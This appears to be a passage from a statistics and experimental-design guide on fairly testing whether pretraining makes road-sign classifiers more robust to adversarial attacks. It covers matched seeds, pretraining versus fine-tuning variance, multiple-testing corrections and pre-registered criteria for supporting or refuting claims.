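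All arms also need the same chance to find good settings. With a single architecture, trials of the same training method and length use the same compute, so matching the number of trials also matches total compute, but not for pretraining, where an adversarial trial uses several times as much compute as a clean one.

The search for settings also involves luck. When Bouthillier and colleagues repeated the search 20 times with the other random choices fixed, the results varied, on average, about as much as when they changed only the initial weights. Ideally, the team running the test would repeat the search for each run of an arm.

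### Fix the test attacks and open the test once

The team lists the final attacks and their radii in the plan before training starts. It can choose the radii on a pilot version of arm 1, aiming for attacks that leave the pilot with perhaps 20% to 60% accuracy, because a gain can't be detected if an attack reduces every arm's accuracy to zero. The pilot isn't part of the final comparison, and the team may not use its results to change how the arms are trained.

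Opening the test once means that nobody trains, tunes or selects a model after seeing the final results. But the attacker's search can't be completely fixed in advance, because a good adaptive attack depends on the model. If a result fails one of the sweep checks, the team should keep the radii as written, strengthen the search, run the stronger search on every arm and keep the worst result for each picture.

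### Matched seeds

A program generates its random choices from a starting number called a seed. With matched seeds, the first run of each arm uses the same random choices wherever possible, the second runs share a different set, and so on. The team then compares the runs in pairs. Matching seeds is compatible with Bouthillier and colleagues' advice to randomise as many sources of variation as possible, because the choices still change from one pair to the next.

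| Random choice | Can the arms share it? |
|---|---|
| Order and random alterations of the sign pictures | Yes |
| Initial weights of the head | Yes |
| Random starts of the attacks, in training and in the test | Yes, wherever both arms face the attack |
| Order of the ImageNet pictures | Yes, among the pretrained arms |
| Encoder weights before any training | Yes |
| Encoder weights when training on road signs begins | No, because pretraining has replaced them |

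Each kind of random choice needs its own generator. Adversarial training draws extra random numbers for its attacks, so if one generator supplies everything, the arms will soon process their images in different orders, even if every program starts from the same seed.

Matching helps when a lucky choice for one arm is also lucky for the other. For n pairs of runs, the standard error of the difference between two arms is

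√( (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) / n )

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two arms, and ρ is the correlation between paired results. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) applies this classical result to simulations that involve learning.

Suppose each arm has a standard deviation of 0.6 points and the team runs five seeds per arm. Without matching, the standard error of the difference between arms is √(2 × 0.36 / 5), or 0.38 points. With matching and a correlation of 0.8 between matched runs, it is √(2 × 0.36 × 0.2 / 5), or 0.17 points. The team would need 25 unmatched runs per arm to get the same standard error.

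A correlation of 0.8 may be optimistic here. Sharma measured correlations of 0.68 to 0.99 in a simulated economy where the two versions differed in a single policy, whereas a pretrained and an unpretrained classifier begin training on road signs with completely different encoder weights.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gives rough evidence that sharing one random choice may help little. It trained groups of five language models and measured how much their final loss varied. The standard deviation was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order changed, and 0.0076 when only the initial weights did. Fixing the data order therefore removed only about 14% of the variance, which implies a correlation of about 0.14 between runs that share only the data order. In the example above, that correlation would lower the standard error only from 0.38 to 0.35. Estimates from five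 models per group are imprecise, but *Physics of Language Models* (2025) also found that the benchmark scores of larger models varied greatly when only the initial weights changed.

Matching can also widen the confidence interval when there are few runs. A 95% interval from five pairs extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the estimate, compared with 2.31 for two separate groups of five. If the results within pairs have a correlation of 0.8, matching still narrows the interval from ±0.88 to ±0.47 points. With no correlation, it widens the interval to ±1.05. With five pairs, matching narrows the interval only if the correlation is above about 0.3. The team should estimate the correlation in a pilot and choose the analysis before the final test, because choosing the narrower interval afterwards would overstate the evidence.

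### Ten fine-tunings of one checkpoint are not ten pretraining runs

Many teams pretrain one model, or download one public checkpoint, and then fine-tune it with several seeds. This measures the random variation from fine-tuning but not from pretraining.

Let σP be the standard deviation between pretraining runs and σF the standard deviation between fine-tunings of the same checkpoint. With k pretraining runs and m fine-tunings of each, the standard error of an arm's average is

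√( σP²/k + σF²/(km) )

More fine-tunings shrink only the second term. With σP = 0.8 and σF = 0.6 points, the results are:

| Pretraining runs | Fine-tunings of each | Total fine-tunings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 0.38 |

Spreading ten fine-tunings over five pretraining runs gives half the standard error of doing all ten from a single run. Even fine-tuning one checkpoint 100 times gives a larger standard error than fine-tuning five separately pretrained checkpoints once each.

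A team with one checkpoint will also underestimate its standard error. It sees only the variation between its ten fine-tunings, so it reports 0.6/√10, or 0.19, when the real figure is 0.82. If it compares two arms with one checkpoint each, it reports a standard error of 0.27 for the difference instead of 1.16. A chance difference of 1.2 points would then look like more than four standard errors.

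For a fixed compute budget, the best number of fine-tunings per pretraining run is σF/σP times the square root of the compute for one pretraining run divided by the compute for one fine-tuning. In the road-sign experiment, pretraining arm 3 takes about 50 times as much compute as adversarial training on the signs, so the best number is 0.75 × √50, or about five. The remaining compute should go to more pretraining runs.

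### How much do pretraining runs vary?

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pretrained the language model BERT 25 times, changing only the initial weights and data order. They then fine-tuned the models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Two models from the same pretraining run agreed on 93.6% of ordinary test examples, while two from different runs agreed on 90.1%. On examples designed to defeat a common shortcut, those figures fell to 88.3% and 81.9%, and accuracy varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining runs.

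Sellam and colleagues also measured how strongly the models associated occupations with gender. They trained five classifiers on each checkpoint and averaged their scores. Across checkpoints, these averages had a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.11. If the choice of checkpoint hadn't mattered, the standard deviation would have been about 0.05.

Newer models show a similar contrast between ordinary and unusual tests. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Average accuracy was mostly stable, but the runs agreed only moderately on individual answers, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. At the largest size, two of the ten runs had loss spikes and ended with unusually low accuracy.

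The plan should state in advance how failed runs will be handled, because dropping them only from the pretrained arm would make that arm look more reliable than it is. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) reports that in one setting, one of its three runs failed to converge. It also notes that repeated pretraining is uncommon at the scale it studied, and cites comparisons of models with 1 to 8 billion weights that used a single run per method.

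In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) measured the two sources of variation separately. They pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of cities, then fine-tuned them on a new geometry task. The final pretraining losses were all within a 5% band, but accuracy on combinations of cities absent from fine-tuning ranged from 7% to 50%. When they fine-tuned 43 of the models ten times each, the pretraining seed accounted for 73.6% of the variance, compared with 64% in the worked example above.

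Low pretraining loss did not reliably identify the good runs. When Yang and Park compared 266 of the models at the same loss, accuracy after fine-tuning still ranged from 8% to 45%. They also paired ten sets of initial weights with ten data orders. How well a set of weights did with its original data order didn't predict how it would do with others, and how well a data order did with its original weights didn't predict how it would do with other weights. This is another reason to expect little from matching only one random choice.

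These studies measured language models, or small similar models, on unattacked inputs. The large variation on unusual inputs suggests that robust accuracy may vary a lot too, but each team has to measure σP for itself. *Pruning DNA Sequence* (2026) usefully reports the spread over three fine-tunings of one checkpoint separately from the spread over three pretraining runs, each fine-tuned once.

A first step that takes little compute is to repeat one arm with new seeds and measure how much its results vary when nothing else changes. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) did this when fine-tuning a language model. The variation between training runs was about twice as large as the error bar researchers usually report, which covers only the choice of test questions.

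### Analysing the pairs

The pretraining run is the unit of analysis. For each run, the team averages the robust accuracies of its fine-tunings and subtracts the average for the matched run in the comparison arm. Five pretraining runs with five fine-tunings each therefore give five differences, not 25.

Here are invented results for claim C, showing how many points arm 3 gained over arm 1 after the same adversarial training:

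| Pair | Gain on the ℓ∞ attack (seen) | Gain on the ℓ2 attack (unseen) | Unseen gain minus seen gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 1.2 | −1.9 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 0.5 | −2.1 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 1.6 | −1.8 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 0.7 | −2.2 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Average | 3.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| 95% interval | 2.6 to 3.4 | 0.5 to 1.5 | −2.2 to −1.8 |

Pretraining helped against both attacks, but less against the unseen one. The last column directly tests the difference between the two gains. A common mistake is to conclude that the gains differ because the one on the seen attack is clear and the one on the unseen attack is not, when the unclear result may just be noisier.

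The comparison also depends on whether the gains are measured in percentage points or relative to arm 1's accuracy. Suppose arm 1 had 48% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack and 10% under the ℓ2 attack, and pretraining added about 3 points and 1 point respectively. The gain is then larger under ℓ∞ in points, but larger under ℓ2 in relative terms, because the number of correct answers rose by 10% under ℓ2 and only about 6% under ℓ∞. The team should therefore say in the plan which measure it will use, and publish the accuracies as well as the gains.

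### Many attacks

Testing many attacks makes false discoveries more likely. If eight independent tests each have a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 34%. Holm's correction controls this risk. The team sorts the tests by p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if pretraining made no difference. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. If the two smallest are 0.004 and 0.011, only the first passes.

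Zaro analysed the five-seed comparison of intrusion detectors with paired t-tests and Holm's correction. The t-test assumes that the differences are roughly normally distributed, which can't be confirmed from five results. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test doesn't need this assumption, but with five pairs its two-sided p-value can't be lower than 0.0625, even if all five differences have the same sign. With eight attacks, the Wilcoxon test would need at least nine pairs to pass Holm's first threshold.

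Counting related results as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Zaro tested four detectors, with five seeds each, to see whether the more robust detectors also caught more new attacks. Treating the 20 results as independent gave a p-value below 0.001, but comparing the four detectors' averages gave 0.21. Likewise, testing five pretraining runs against eight attacks does not give 40 independent results.

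The analysis also has to allow for the limited number of test pictures. Sellam and colleagues' Multi-Bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples of pretraining runs and test examples, both with replacement, and recalculates the difference each time. For matched runs, it uses the same draws in both arms.

What is resampled can change the conclusion. In one of Sellam and colleagues' comparisons, the p-value was 0.005 when they resampled only the runs, 0.053 when they resampled only the examples, and 0.132 when they resampled both. They had 25 pretraining runs per method. With only five, a simple bootstrap over runs gives intervals roughly a third too narrow, so the t-based interval is safer for the error from variation between runs.

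Researchers should report results for each attack before any average. Suppose arm 1 has 40% accuracy under each of two unseen attacks, while arm 3 has 60% under one and 30% under the other. Pretraining raises the average by five points but lowers the worst result by ten. If an attacker can choose between the attacks, the relevant score is the share of pictures that the model classifies correctly under every attack.

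Different ways of combining results can also produce different rankings. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* ranks models by how many rivals each one beats. If it ranked them by total accuracy instead, the third-ranked model after long fine-tuning would move ahead of the second.

Someone who will train only one model may also want to know how often a pretrained run beats an unpretrained one. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend basing decisions on this probability as well as on the average gain. If the average gain is 0.5 points and scores in each arm have a standard deviation of 0.6, a pretrained run beats an independent unpretrained one only about 72% of the time. More repetitions would estimate the average gain more precisely but would not change this probability.

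### Which results would support or refute each claim?

In the next table, one arm "beats" another if the whole 95% interval for its gain on the unseen attacks lies above the margin in the written claim, here two points. It "fails to beat" the other if the whole interval lies below the margin. If the interval includes the margin, the result is undecided and the team needs more runs.

| Claim | Supported if | Weakened if | Refuted if |
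|---|---|---|---|
| A. Clean pretraining alone protects | After clean training on the signs, arm 3 beats arms 1 and 2 | The gain appears only at radii too small to matter in use | Arm 3 fails to beat arm 1 at every radius in the claim |
| B. Adversarial pretraining protects against other attacks | Arm 4, after clean training on the signs, beats both arm 3 with the same training and arm 1 with ℓ∞ adversarial training | Arm 4 beats arm 3 but not ordinary adversarial training | Arm 4 fails to beat arm 3 |
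| C. Pretraining makes later adversarial training carry over better | After the same adversarial training, arm 3 beats arms 1 and 2 | Arm 3 beats arm 1 but not arm 2 | Arm 3 fails to beat arm 1 |

By these rules, the invented results above refute the team's written claim. The gain on the ℓ2 attack was real, but its interval of 0.5 to 1.5 points lies entirely below the two points the team claimed. The results would not have refuted a weaker claim, but the team would need new data to test one fairly.

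Some versions of the claims require more evidence. If supervised pretraining in arm 5 does as well as arm 3, pretraining may still help, but the benefit isn't specific to learning without labels. If arm 3 keeps 3% accuracy where arm 1 keeps none, the result could support a weak version of claim A with a margin of two points, but it refutes the idea that clean pretraining makes a classifier safe to use under attack. The example is also evidence against the claim that pretrained features are inherently more general, because the gain was smaller on the unseen attack.

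A refutation applies only to the encoder, data and attacks in the experiment, not to pretraining in general.

### What can a team conclude from one public checkpoint?

A team with one checkpoint can draw reliable conclusions about that checkpoint, which Sellam and colleagues distinguish from the procedure that produced it. A team choosing between two public encoders may only need to know which one makes the safer road-sign classifier, and it can find out by fine-tuning each encoder many times and testing the resulting classifiers with strong attacks.

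The team can't attribute the win to the pretraining method on this evidence. If σP is 0.8 points, the difference between the scores of two checkpoints made by the same method would have a standard deviation of 1.1 points, however many times the team fine-tuned them. A gap of up to about 2.2 points could therefore easily be due to chance, and a larger one could still come from a confound such as size or data.

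A single self-supervised encoder with no accuracy left under a valid attack is enough to refute the claim that self-supervised pretraining always protects a classifier. But a single robust encoder doesn't show that its pretraining method usually works.

Repeating only part of pretraining can help, but it may miss much of the variation. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last 10% of one pretraining run with three different sets of data, and found a standard deviation of 0.1 points in average benchmark accuracy. Repeating only the end of a run can't reveal differences that arose earlier. In Yang and Park's experiment, some models reached the matched loss about a third of the way through pretraining, and the models' results at that loss had a correlation of 0.84 with their final results.

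The team could also estimate σP by pretraining a small version of the encoder several times. Van der Wal and colleagues found that small models were a good guide to how larger models' representations develop during training. But both of their failed runs were at the largest size, so a small-scale estimate may be too low.
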